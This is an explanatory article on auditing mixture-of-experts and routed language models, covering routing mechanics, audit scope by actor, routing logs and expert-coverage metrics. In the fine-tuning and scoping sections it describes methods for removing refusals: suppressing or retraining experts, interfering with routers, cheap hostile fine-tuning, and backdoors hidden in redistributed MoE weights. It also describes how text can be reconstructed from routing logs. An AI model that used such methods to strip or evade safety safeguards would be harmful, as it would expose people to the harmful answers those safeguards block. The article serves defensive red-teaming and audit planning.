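# Red-teaming mixture-of-experts and routed AI models: scope, staffing and reporting

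## How routed models work and what a red team does

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In a conventional ("dense") model, every layer uses all of its parameters, the numbers learned in training, to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. This lets developers build a very large model that runs with the computation of a much smaller one. Several of the best-known open models use this design, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4.

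Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its failures before a malicious attacker does. With a language model, red teams mostly look for harmful answers, such as working instructions for a crime. A red team that types prompts and reads replies treats the model as a single object. An MoE model is stored as a single object, but it runs a different selection of its parts for each token, which makes it harder to say how much of the model a test has reached.

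### Inside an MoE layer

Each layer of a dense model contains one feed-forward network, which transforms every token's representation. An MoE layer replaces that network with several experts and puts a small component called the router in front of them. Each token reaches the router as a list of numbers, x, called its hidden state, which depends on both the token and the text before it.

The router multiplies x by a matrix and so produces one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest. A function called softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each selected expert then computes its own output from x, and the layer adds up these outputs, each multiplied by its weight. In the notation of Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, the layer's output is

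y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it.

Take one token, four experts and k = 2, with invented numbers and outputs only two numbers long (real ones run to thousands):

| Expert | Router score | Selected? | Weight | Output | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | no | – | not computed | – |
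| 2 | 3.0 | yes | 0.73 | (4, 0) | (2.92, 0) |
| 3 | 0.2 | no | – | not computed | – |
| 4 | 2.0 | yes | 0.27 | (1, 2) | (0.27, 0.54) |

The layer passes on the sum, (3.19, 0.54). The computer doesn't run experts 1 and 3 for this token, so they contribute nothing to the sum.

Expert 1 was not selected because its score was a tenth of a point too low. Suppose it had scored 2.1 and produced (−2, 1) for this token. It would have displaced expert 4, and the layer would have passed on about (2.27, 0.29). A small change to one score can replace one whole sub-network with another, and a dense layer has no equivalent.

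Models differ in how they compute the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the gpt-oss models apply softmax only to the selected experts, as in the table. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) describes a version that applies softmax to all the experts before selecting any. Under that rule, experts 2 and 4 would have weights of 0.57 and 0.21, and the remaining weight would go to experts that don't run. Anyone comparing routing weights from two models has to know which rule each follows.

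Many designs add a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router decides. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the shared expert is meant to hold common knowledge that all tokens need, so the routed experts don't each need a copy. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with one shared expert and 64 routed ones, 8 of which are active at a time. It reports that in the developers' trials, models without a shared expert tended to do worse, while adding a second one helped little. Qwen3 left out the shared expert, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from model training, notes that the later Qwen3.5-397B-A17B brought it back. Testers can exercise a shared expert with any prompt, but no prompt is guaranteed to exercise a particular routed expert.

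### Total and active parameters

An MoE model has two parameter counts. The total count includes every parameter in the file, while the active count includes only those used to process one token. Each of gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers has 128 experts and selects 4 per token. OpenAI reports 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active parameters for the model.

The card's breakdown shows where the smaller number comes from. The expert layers hold 114.71 billion parameters, but each token uses only 4 of the 128 experts, or 3.58 billion parameters. Attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, runs for every token and adds 0.96 billion. OpenAI also counts the table that converts the final hidden state into tokens (about 0.58 billion) but leaves out the equally large table that converts tokens into numbers at the start. The total is 5.12 billion, which matches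 the published figure up to rounding.

So about 4.4% of the parameters are active for a token, although only 3.1% of the experts are. *What Broke & Why* warns against confusing these two fractions. The gap is wider in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts (6.25%) for each token. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports 3.3 billion active parameters for this model, which is nearly 11% of its 30.5 billion. Neither fraction measures how much of the model a test has covered, because both describe one token, and a reply of several hundred tokens uses many more experts than a single token does.

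### Why nobody can test every combination

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and 8 experts per layer are active for each token. The model therefore has 6,144 experts, and each token passes through 384 of them. For one token in one layer, there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128.

A machine that tried a million combinations of experts a second would get through all those in one layer in under 17 days. But the choices in different layers multiply, and the count for all 48 layers has 584 digits. Even testing every combination once would not be conclusive, because what a group of experts does depends on the hidden state it receives.

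Most of those combinations presumably never occur. The router selects experts from the hidden state by a fixed rule, so only the combinations that some real text produces matter to a user. Nobody has a list of these, and a tester who can only enter text cannot select one directly. The red team therefore has to sample inputs and keep some record of which experts they reach, since individual experts, unlike combinations, are few enough to count.

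Expert counts are growing. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with one shared expert and 384 routed experts, and activates 6 of the routed experts per token. The model has 23,424 routed experts in total and 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. In its first three layers, a fixed formula assigns experts based on the token's identity, without a learned router, so context does not affect the choice. *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) uses a specification for a larger design with 92 layers of 896 experts each, or 82,432 in total.

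### What experts specialise in

Recent studies do not support the idea that each "expert" is a sub-network for a professional field such as law or medicine, although they disagree about what the experts do instead. If experts were divided by field, an audit could pick out the chemistry expert and test it closely.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to label hundreds of experts in three MoE models, based on the passages where each expert contributed most. A second language model then used each label alone to distinguish passages that suited the expert from passages that suited its neighbours. Most labels scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most described narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), completing the suffixes of chemical names, or responding to the administrative geography of Iran. Only a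 few experts came close to covering an ordinary subject, such as patent and legal documents.

Lasy and colleagues found a less tidy pattern, in which experts have some thematic coherence but each handles a mix of largely unrelated things. For each expert, they took the 20 fine-grained text features that best predict that the router will select it, and grouped them by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 would fall into one group. The average was 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, a small open research model, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment.

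They offer two reasons why training would produce this. The first is that features that seldom appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other, while closely related ones would interfere. The second is load balancing. Developers usually penalise a router that sends most tokens to a few experts, so if a training batch happens to contain mostly medical text, the penalty spreads that text across all the experts.

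Both teams examined OLMoE, so the choice of model does not explain the gap between their findings. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions they asked. Herbst and colleagues labelled each expert by the passages where it changed the result most, and an expert can have one obvious job in those passages and various others where its effect is smaller.

In a third account, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) doubt that the patterns mean much to a human reader. Because the router is a linear map, it gives similar scores to tokens with similar hidden states. Specialisation therefore follows from how the model arranges its hidden states, which is poorly understood even in dense models. The researchers also found that routing on a prompt does not predict routing during the reply. Prompts with different meanings could activate nearly the same experts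 while the model processed them, then different experts once it began generating the reply. This matters for testing because harm appears in the reply.

The newest study partly reconciles these views. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined neurons, the individual units inside an expert. For each domain, such as mathematics, medicine or code, they listed the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Neurons therefore specialise by domain, but they are scattered over experts that serve several domains. Experts with an excess of a domain's neurons still received a larger share of the routing for that domain than for others, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by under 4 in the older Qwen1.5-MoE.

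A set of prompts that covers law, medicine and chemistry may still not activate some experts, so a list of topics is a poor substitute for a list of experts. Even when the router selects an expert, that expert may contribute little to a particular feature. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B the router's weights decline gradually across the 8 selected experts, but a few of them make most of the contribution to any one interpretable feature.

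### Routing between whole models

Some services also use a model router, which sits outside the models and decides which complete model answers a request, for instance a cheap one for small talk and a larger one for a hard proof. It typically chooses once per request, whereas routing inside an MoE model happens for every token in every MoE layer. The candidate models may have had different safety training, so one can refuse a harmful request that another would answer, and the user may have no way to tell which model replied. Any of the candidates may itself be an MoE model, so the two kinds of routing can occur together. DeepSeek-AI also uses "expert" for whole specialist models, which it trains separately for mathematics, coding and other domains and then distils into a single model. These specialists are a step in training, and no router chooses between them when a user sends a request.

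### Red teaming, benchmarks and audits

Three activities are often called safety testing. One is benchmark evaluation, which runs a fixed set of prompts under a fixed scoring rule. For example, Marbut and colleagues ran 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection, against three MoE models. The fixed set makes results comparable between models and over time, but it reveals only the kinds of failure its compilers thought of.

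Red teamers adapt as an attacker would, choosing each attempt based on how the model responded to earlier ones. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but repeated failures prove little, because the testers may have lacked skill or stopped too soon. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI simulated an attacker by training versions of the model to be more dangerous in biology and cyber operations. Its internal safety group concluded that even these versions fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold.

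An audit is an examination against stated criteria, with a defined scope and a record that someone else can check. It can include benchmark runs and red teaming, and the testers must also report what they did not examine. For a dense model, that report covers topics, languages and attack methods, and for an MoE model it also covers experts and the conditions under which the model ran.

### What testers count and what they can see

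The two most common measures are the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines or redirects, and the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of adversarial attempts that produce a response judged harmful under a stated rule. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor answer. The judge that Marbut and colleagues used put such replies, including incoherent text, in a third category. If a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests, answers 20 and produces nonsense for 10, its refusal rate is 70% and its ASR is 20%. With MoE models the third category can grow large, because a test that disables experts may break the model. The refusal rate then falls even though the model is no more useful to an attacker. *SAFEX* (2025), a framework for finding the experts that refusal depends on, reports its main result as a drop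 in refusal rate, so its figures cannot be compared directly with an ASR from another study.

What testers can measure depends on their access level, meaning what they may see and change. Routed models need finer levels than the usual division between black-box work, done without access to the model's internals, and white-box work, which requires it. At the lowest level, testers send text and read the model's replies. With a routing log, they can also see which experts the router selected for each token and how much weight it gave each one. If they control the settings, they can repeat a test with, for example, a different number of experts per token. With access to the model's weights, they can disable an expert or retrain the model and measure what changes.

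A higher level does not always include the ones below it. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and inspect every expert without knowing what settings a company uses to serve it to customers. OpenAI calls its document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems. It also argues that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. Testers need the weights to do this.

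Most outsiders start from the lowest level of access, where they see only text. They do not see which experts handled a prompt or which others took over once the reply began. They cannot tell whether a refusal depended on many experts or a few, and Marbut and colleagues found refusal unevenly distributed across the models they studied. They also cannot tell whether expert capacity, a limit on how many tokens one expert accepts at a time, changed the route during the test.

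## Deciding what the audit covers

An audit can't cover every route through a model, so its planners have to decide whose behaviour worries them. A customer who types text, a company that runs the model on its own machines and a stranger who has downloaded the weights can do very different things to the same MoE model. A test that is informative about one may be worthless for another. It makes sense to begin the scope by asking who can influence routing, and how.

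*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes prompting, whether manual or automated, as the dominant way to look for bad behaviour. Prompting tests what a customer with only a text box could do, so much red teaming leaves out people with other kinds of access.

### What official guidance says about scope

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets the scope largely by whether an organisation built its model, adapted someone else's, downloaded an open one, or uses a commercial one through an API. Testers can generally do only black-box tests on a commercial model, but they can also do white-box tests on an open one. The planners also choose which attackers to assume, from an outsider on the internet to an administrator in the data centre. They decide how firmly to confirm a weakness, since showing that an attack might work takes less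 effort than carrying it out. The guide warns that results from a test copy may differ from those in the live service. This warning is especially important for an MoE model, because the two may run under different serving configurations.

The guide's chapters on planning and scope don't mention routing or MoE models, and they recommend consulting experts such as doctors and lawyers. In a separate summary, the Japan AI Safety Institute lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the organisations whose practice it drew on. Its short accounts of them cover staffing and published data sets and guides, but not routing.

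The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer. Developers who sign this voluntary code accept that a risk assessment should consider the system's architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, because these can change how well safeguards work. Routing is part of the architecture, although the code's recitals and opening commitments don't mention it. The code also supports scoping by actor. Under one of its appendices, developers should match their test methods to the capabilities of potential misusers and to the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). But the code will not cover most companies that host or adapt MoE models. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the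 obligations it addresses, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

NIST, the US standards institute, has published drafts on related subjects. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft about benchmarks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a later draft, which sets out four stages for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. An audit team can borrow the general method from all these documents, but it has to work out for itself how to audit routing.

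### Who can influence routing

| Actor | What the actor can change | Tests that apply | Results that bear on real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| API user | Only the text, and through it the hidden states that the router scores | Adversarial prompting on the live service, with a routing log if the provider supplies one | Harmful answers obtained by text alone |
| API user with fine-tuning access | Text, plus some of the model's behaviour through the provider's training service | The same prompts before and after fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on harmless data | A loss of refusals that the provider's checks fail to stop |
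| Hosting company | The serving configuration: precision, batching, expert capacity, experts per token | The same prompts under each configuration in use | A fall in refusals under a setting that a host really uses |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Experts, routers and settings | Fine-tuning, refusal removal without training, expert suppression | What the model can do once its refusals are gone |
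| Upstream supplier | Everything before handing the model over, and nothing afterwards | Comparison with the original weights, checks on the model's origin, broad expert coverage | Behaviour that the original release does not show |

A company can appear in several rows. A firm that downloads an open model, fine-tunes it and sells access to it is a downloader, a host and an upstream supplier, so its auditors should work through all three rows.

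API users need the most care because their abilities are easy to overestimate. Suppose that disabling a dozen experts halves a model's refusal rate. An API user can't disable those experts, so the finding matters for that user only if some wording makes the router avoid them or reduces what they contribute. Showing that takes a separate experiment with text. API users can, however, affect one another. If a host processes requests in batches and limits expert capacity, one customer's text can use up the capacity of an expert that another customer's text would have used.

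Fine-tuning access gets its own row because it gives API users some of the power they would have if they could download the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten hostile training examples, at a cost of under $0.20, were enough to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service. That model is now old, and providers screen the training data that customers upload, but *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of tampering methods, includes attacks designed to get past such screening.

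The upstream supplier is the hardest actor to test for, because the recipient may not know that anything has changed. *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who holds an MoE model's weights can hide unwanted behaviour in the model before redistributing it, and needs no control over it afterwards. Ordinary prompting may not reveal this behaviour, so the recipient should first try to establish where the file came from and whether it matches the original.

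### The objection from fine-tuning

There is a good argument that tests on single experts are a waste of time for open models, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international scientific assessment, concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and lists fine-tuning as one method. Fine-tuning works on both dense and MoE models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained gpt-oss, an MoE model, to refusal rates near 0% while keeping its capabilities. If an attacker can already remove nearly all refusals by a familiar method, finding that a change to a few experts removes some of them reveals no new danger.

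One reply is that changing a few experts takes less effort. Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (*GateBreaker*) weakened the safeguards of eight MoE models without any training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*RASET*, 2026) did so in five by retraining experts that held less than 1% of each model's parameters.

This reply is weaker than it looks because ordinary methods also need little computation. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) includes a method that removes refusals without training and doesn't use routing. It takes less computation than fine-tuning, and in the toolkit's tests it did less damage to answers to harmless questions. A fair comparison therefore tests an expert-level change against the ordinary method that needs the least computation on the same model. Zhang and colleagues' method beat its three main baselines, which were a text-based attack and two methods that interfere with experts or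 routing. That doesn't establish that it beats ordinary fine-tuning.

Testing expert-level changes matters more when a developer claims that its open weights resist tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that models with defences against fine-tuning remained vulnerable to simpler methods that need no training, and it recommends testing against both kinds of attack. An expert-level change is another way around such a defence, so a developer who has never tried one lacks some of the evidence for its claim, even if fine-tuning unprotected models is cheap.

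Knowing which experts refusal depends on also gives a developer some idea where to strengthen it, though the evidence on the right place is mixed so far. In *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues made MoE models less safe by interfering with routers alone, and they propose disabling unsafe routes and training routers with safety in mind. Zhang and colleagues found that routing changed much more with the topic of a request than with whether the model refused it. They suggest that the router picks experts by topic and that refusal often arises inside those experts, in which case developers would need to modify the experts themselves.

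These findings are compatible, because sending tokens away from the experts that produce refusals could break refusal even if the router never sorts requests by harmfulness. But the findings suggest different fixes, and a developer would have to test its own model to choose between them.

The third reply, about hosts, is the most convincing. A host that lowers numerical precision or uses fewer experts per token is usually trying to save money, not to remove the safeguards as the objection assumes, and it retrains nothing. If refusals fall as a result, every customer of that host gets a less safe model, including those who could never fine-tune anything. How often this happens is an empirical question. Jiang and colleagues warn that harmful changes in routing "may naturally occur", but they interfered with the routers deliberately, so their results show that routing can affect safety, not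 that an ordinary host will cause harmful changes by accident. This reply therefore justifies only testing the serving configuration, since suppressing experts one at a time is useful to a host mainly for explaining a fall in refusals that it has already seen.

So the replies hold for different actors:

- **Malicious downloaders.** The objection stands, except where the developer claims tamper resistance. Locating the experts that matter doesn't help much here, because a downloader can undo the repair.
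- **Developers, and firms that adapt open models in good faith.** The reply about repair holds. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* notes that even fine-tuning on harmless data can damage safeguards by accident, and a firm that knew which experts mattered might be able to leave them alone.
- **Hosts.** The reply about settings holds, and the objection hardly applies.
- **API users.** Without fine-tuning access they can't use the method on which the objection rests. They can't disable experts either, so suppression results don't measure the risk they pose.
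- **Upstream suppliers.** The objection misses the danger, which is a hidden change. A recipient would notice a model that had openly lost its refusals, but to find a concealed alteration it needs to know where to look, so a version of the reply about location holds.

### Three scoping examples

Suppose an insurer buys access to a closed MoE model for an assistant that helps customers with claims. The essential tests are adversarial prompts sent through the API the assistant will use, with the same standing instructions and filters. The testers should repeat them on different days, since the provider may change its serving configuration without notice. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that commercial terms may limit the number of queries, so the insurer should agree on the volume with the provider beforehand. If the insurer plans to fine-tune the model through the provider, it also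 has to repeat the tests on the fine-tuned version.

A routing log from the provider would let the insurer report expert coverage, but it would be optional because a harmful answer is harmful whichever experts produced it. Suppression tests are also optional, and only the provider could run them, perhaps to explain a weakness that the prompts had exposed. Suppressing experts in an open model and applying the results to this one would be pointless. Testing what someone could do with the weights is also pointless unless the audit covers their theft.

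The priorities are different for a laboratory that is about to publish the weights of a model the size of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The laboratory can't recall the weights once people have copied them, so it has to run the most important tests before release. The first priority is to measure what the model can do after its refusals have been removed, both by fine-tuning and by a method that needs no training. *TamperBench* criticises the common practice of testing only the original model, which can make safeguards look more robust than they are. The laboratory should also measure the refusal rate under the configurations that hosts are likely to use, and again after harmless fine-tuning, because most people who adapt the model will mean no harm.

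For a downloadable model, testing expert suppression is optional, but it becomes essential if the laboratory claims the model resists tampering. The tests can also guide repairs before release. Finding the smallest group of experts whose suppression stops the model refusing doesn't help estimate what a malicious downloader could achieve, because that person has easier methods. Testing the filters on the laboratory's website doesn't show how well the downloaded model is protected, because a downloader doesn't have to run them.

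The third case is a shopping site whose model router sends simple questions to a small model and difficult ones to a large one. The testers have to record which model answered each request, because a pooled refusal rate is useless without that information. They should also send every harmful test request to each model directly, and then to the service as a whole. Suppose the large model refuses 99% of harmful requests and the small one 80%, and the router happens to send nine-tenths of the test requests to the large model. The service as a whole then refuses 97.1%, even though a person whose harmful requests reach the small model is refused only 80% of the time.

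The Japan AI Safety Institute advises classifying each language model in a system by how the organisation obtained it, which helps set the audit's scope. If the site runs the small model from open weights and reaches the large one through an API, expert-level tests are optional for the small model, but the site cannot run them on the large one. The institute also warns that a well-tested external model does not guarantee a secure system, so testing the two models separately is not enough.

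### Stating exclusions

Readers of an audit need to know which actors it does not cover. They can't learn this from "Internal components were out of scope." The insurer's auditors could instead write: "We tested the live API from 2 to 13 March with its default settings. We had no routing log, so we do not know which experts our prompts reached. We did not test fine-tuned versions, and we do not know what someone with the weights could do." A reader who plans to fine-tune the model would then know that the audit does not cover fine-tuned versions.

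It also helps to give the reason for each exclusion. Auditors may leave out suppression tests because they had no access to the weights, or because they judged that the results would not matter for the actors in scope. Better access would remove the first reason, but readers may dispute the second. The best-practice document on evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, sets a clear boundary. It excludes red teaming by name, including the parts that testers could automate, such as refusal tests. It also excludes tests of AI agents, explaining the extra problems they involve and directing readers to other guidance.

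Auditors should list untested conditions as well as untested components. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models, observes that tests of tampering rarely specify whether the model was in thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, even though this measurably changes the results. The list should also cover numerical precision and the number of experts per token. Auditors should report tests that found nothing separately from tests that were never run.

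### Changes that reopen the scope

The Japan AI Safety Institute treats red teaming as something to repeat, for reasons that include new threats, further training, and changes to security measures or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation). Signatories of the European code promise lighter evaluations at trigger points they set in advance, for example by time, training compute, user access or the computing power available at inference. If the results warrant it, they broaden the assessment or carry out a full one. They needn't repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

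The same approach suits MoE models, with some triggers for retesting that general guidance doesn't list. When a host cuts the number of experts per token from 8 to 6, the testers can rerun a fixed set of prompts and extend the testing if refusals change by more than they normally do between runs. A new precision, batching method or capacity limit calls for the same check. A new system prompt does too, because it changes the text before every user's request and so may change the routing, even though the weights stay the same.

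After a model is retrained, expert 17 in layer 20 keeps its number but may do a different job, so testers can't rely on old routing logs or suppression results. Removing or merging experts has a similar effect and may also change the numbering. When a service adds a model to its model router's options, testers need to examine the new model and repeat the tests of the whole service. Direct tests of the other models remain valid if those models' weights and settings have not changed.

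The scope also depends on who has access. If the insurer's provider begins to offer fine-tuning, a new row of the table applies, even though the model is the same. If the provider publishes the weights, all the tests for downloaders become relevant immediately.

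## Recording routing and measuring coverage

A red team can learn which experts its tests reach, without changing its prompts, by having the serving software record the router's selections during the tests. This record is called a routing log. Much of the necessary software already exists because developers want the same record for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Generation and training usually run in different programs, and small numerical differences between them can change which experts the router selects. When this happens, training adjusts experts that had no part in the answer. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposed recording the selections during generation and reusing them in training. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), the serving program SGLang can return the selections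 along with the generated tokens. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes another serving program, vLLM, writing them to a memory buffer during generation.

The same numerical differences affect audits. If testers save only the transcripts and later run them through another copy of the model to see the routing, the route may differ from the one that produced the reply. Testers should therefore log the routing during the test.

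### What the log contains

For every token and every MoE layer, the log holds the numbers of the k experts that the router selected, preferably with their weights. Here are three invented entries for a model that selects two experts per token:

| Test | Token | Phase | Layer | Experts | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | 57 | prompt | 20 | 17, 93 | 0.61, 0.39 |
| 0412 | 57 | prompt | 21 | 4, 88 | 0.55, 0.45 |
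| 0412 | 131 | reply | 20 | 17, 40 | 0.90, 0.10 |

Records made for reinforcement learning typically omit the weights in the last column, because training recomputes them, so an audit team that wants them has to ask for them. Expert numbers are enough to calculate coverage, but the weights are needed to see that expert 40 contributed little in the third entry.

The phase column records whether each token was processed as part of the prompt or the reply. The model processes the whole prompt first, then generates the reply one token at a time. A log of the prompt phase alone shows only how the model processed a request, including requests it then refused. The reply can follow a quite different route, so testers should report the two phases separately. The final token of a reply has no entry because the model stops before processing it.

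When many requests begin with the same system prompt, a server often caches its computation for that text and reuses it, which leaves the log with no routing entries for the shared text unless they are saved too. *T1* (2026), a report on training an agent, describes storing the routing records alongside the cached computation. The same few hundred tokens then appear in every test and inflate the counts, so it makes sense to count them once.

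The T1 developers also stop a run if its routing record is missing, because dropping the affected sample would leave only samples that were recorded successfully. Auditors should likewise keep a test whose log failed and report the failure, especially if logging tends to fail on long replies.

### Storage and privacy

An audit's routing logs take up little storage. A log of Qwen3-30B-A3B holds 384 expert numbers per token. *T1* uses four bytes for each number, or 1,536 bytes per token, so a session of 33,000 tokens takes about 48 MiB. *T1* reports that logging adds less than 3% overhead to generation.

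One byte per expert number is enough for a layer of 128 experts, as *EPIC* (2026) shows for the same model. It calculates storage for 512 responses, each stored at a maximum length of 18,432 tokens including the prompt. One copy of the expert numbers takes 3.375 GiB at one byte each and 13.5 GiB at four. Actual memory use can be higher because the software makes temporary copies while it gathers the records. A red-team exercise of 300,000 tokens would need only about 115 MB at one byte per expert number. Adding a two-byte weight for each would triple that. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs two bytes per expert number because it has more experts per layer than one byte can represent.

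Privacy is a bigger problem than disk space, because text can be reconstructed from a list of expert numbers. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text and trained a second model to recover the text from the expert numbers alone. On new 32-token passages, it got 91.2% of the tokens exactly right. A simpler decoder that considered each token in isolation got 63.1%.

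This is less surprising given how much information a log contains. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the expert selections across all 24 layers carry up to 206 bits per token, although much of that information is about context or is repeated across layers.

Their attack had favourable conditions because the passages were short, the attacker saw every layer, and the training data came from the same model. They did not test whether a decoder trained on one model works on another. Adding random errors to the log made recovery worse but did not prevent it. They advise protecting expert selections as carefully as the text itself, so any rules limiting who may receive the transcripts should also cover the log.

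### Summarising the log

The simplest summary is selection frequency, which can mean two easily confused things. One is the expert's share of all selections in its layer, and these shares add up to 1. The other is the fraction of tokens routed to the expert, and these fractions add up to k, the number of experts selected per token. If Qwen3-30B-A3B used its experts evenly, each would receive 0.78% of the selections in its layer but process 6.25% of the tokens.

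Entropy describes how evenly a layer spreads its selections. If pᵢ is expert i's share, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where an unused expert adds zero. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of experts, exp(H), which is easier to read. Four experts with equal shares give exp(H) = 4, and a single expert with every selection gives 1. For shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H = 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.940, and exp(H) is about 2.6. All four experts ran, but the selections were as concentrated as if the layer had divided them equally among 2.6.

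exp(H) depends on the length of the text. A single token in Qwen3-30B-A3B gives exp(H) = 8 because it selects eight experts once each, and a longer text has more chances to select others. Comparing long harmful prompts with short harmless ones would therefore partly measure the difference in length.

Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, calculated these summaries for 500 benign and 500 malicious prompts on five MoE models. They report the effective number as a share of the experts in a layer, averaged over prompts and layers. The last column gives the number of experts that are among the ten most used in the whole model for both benign and malicious prompts.

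| Model | Routed experts | Effective share, benign | Effective share, malicious | Shared top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1,440 | 74.5% | 74.6% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 1,728 | 61.4% | 58.9% | 6 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 63.6% | 60.8% | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 34.8% | 34.5% | 7 |

The effective number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B was therefore about 44 of 128 per layer for both kinds of prompt. Two random lists of ten from its 6,144 experts would almost never share one, so an overlap of seven is very large. Mixtral's lower overlap is probably less meaningful than it looks, because when a model uses its experts almost equally, tiny differences decide which ones make the top ten.

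Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the arbitrary cut-off at ten by comparing all the shares. Let P be the shares for benign prompts, Q the shares for harmful ones, and M their average. The divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no expert in common. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for benign prompts and 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for harmful prompts, the divergence is about 0.015. Siddiky and colleagues found values between 0.0074 and 0.0408, so harmful and benign prompts were routed to mostly the same experts in similar proportions.

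Even these small differences may not all come from harmfulness, because the benign and malicious prompts came from different public collections and also differ in style and subject. The figures cover only prompt tokens. None of these measures shows whether an expert affects refusal. Testing that requires interfering with the expert.

### Expert coverage

Expert coverage is the share of experts that a set of test prompts has exercised at least a stated number of times. The figure depends heavily on that threshold. Suppose an audit of Qwen3-30B-A3B finds that its tests reached 5,990 of the 6,144 experts at least once, and 5,530 of them at least 100 times. Coverage is 97.5% at a threshold of one and 90.0% at a threshold of 100. If only 5,222 experts were reached at least 100 times on reply tokens, coverage of the replies is 85.0% at that threshold. Reporting only "97.5% coverage" would therefore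 be misleading. The calculation should exclude shared experts, because they would raise the figure whatever the test prompts were.

Rare experts are what limits coverage. A test of 300,000 tokens gives each expert in this model an average of 18,750 selections, but an average is no help with an expert that the router selects for 1 token in 100,000. The test should reach that expert 3 times. If each selection is independent of the others, the probability of missing it altogether is

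(1 − 0.00001)^300,000 ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 5%.

In a model with 60 such experts, about three would not be activated during testing. Reducing each expert's chance of being missed to 1% would take about 460,000 tokens.

In real text, an expert's selections cluster, because a passage tends to stay on one topic. An expert that handles the administrative geography of Iran, like one that Herbst and colleagues labelled, may run many times in one answer and then not at all in the next thousand answers. Suppose the expert averages 1 token in 100,000 but is selected in runs of 30. A test of 300,000 tokens then contains only 0.1 runs on average, and the chance of missing the expert is about 90%, compared with 5% if selections were independent.

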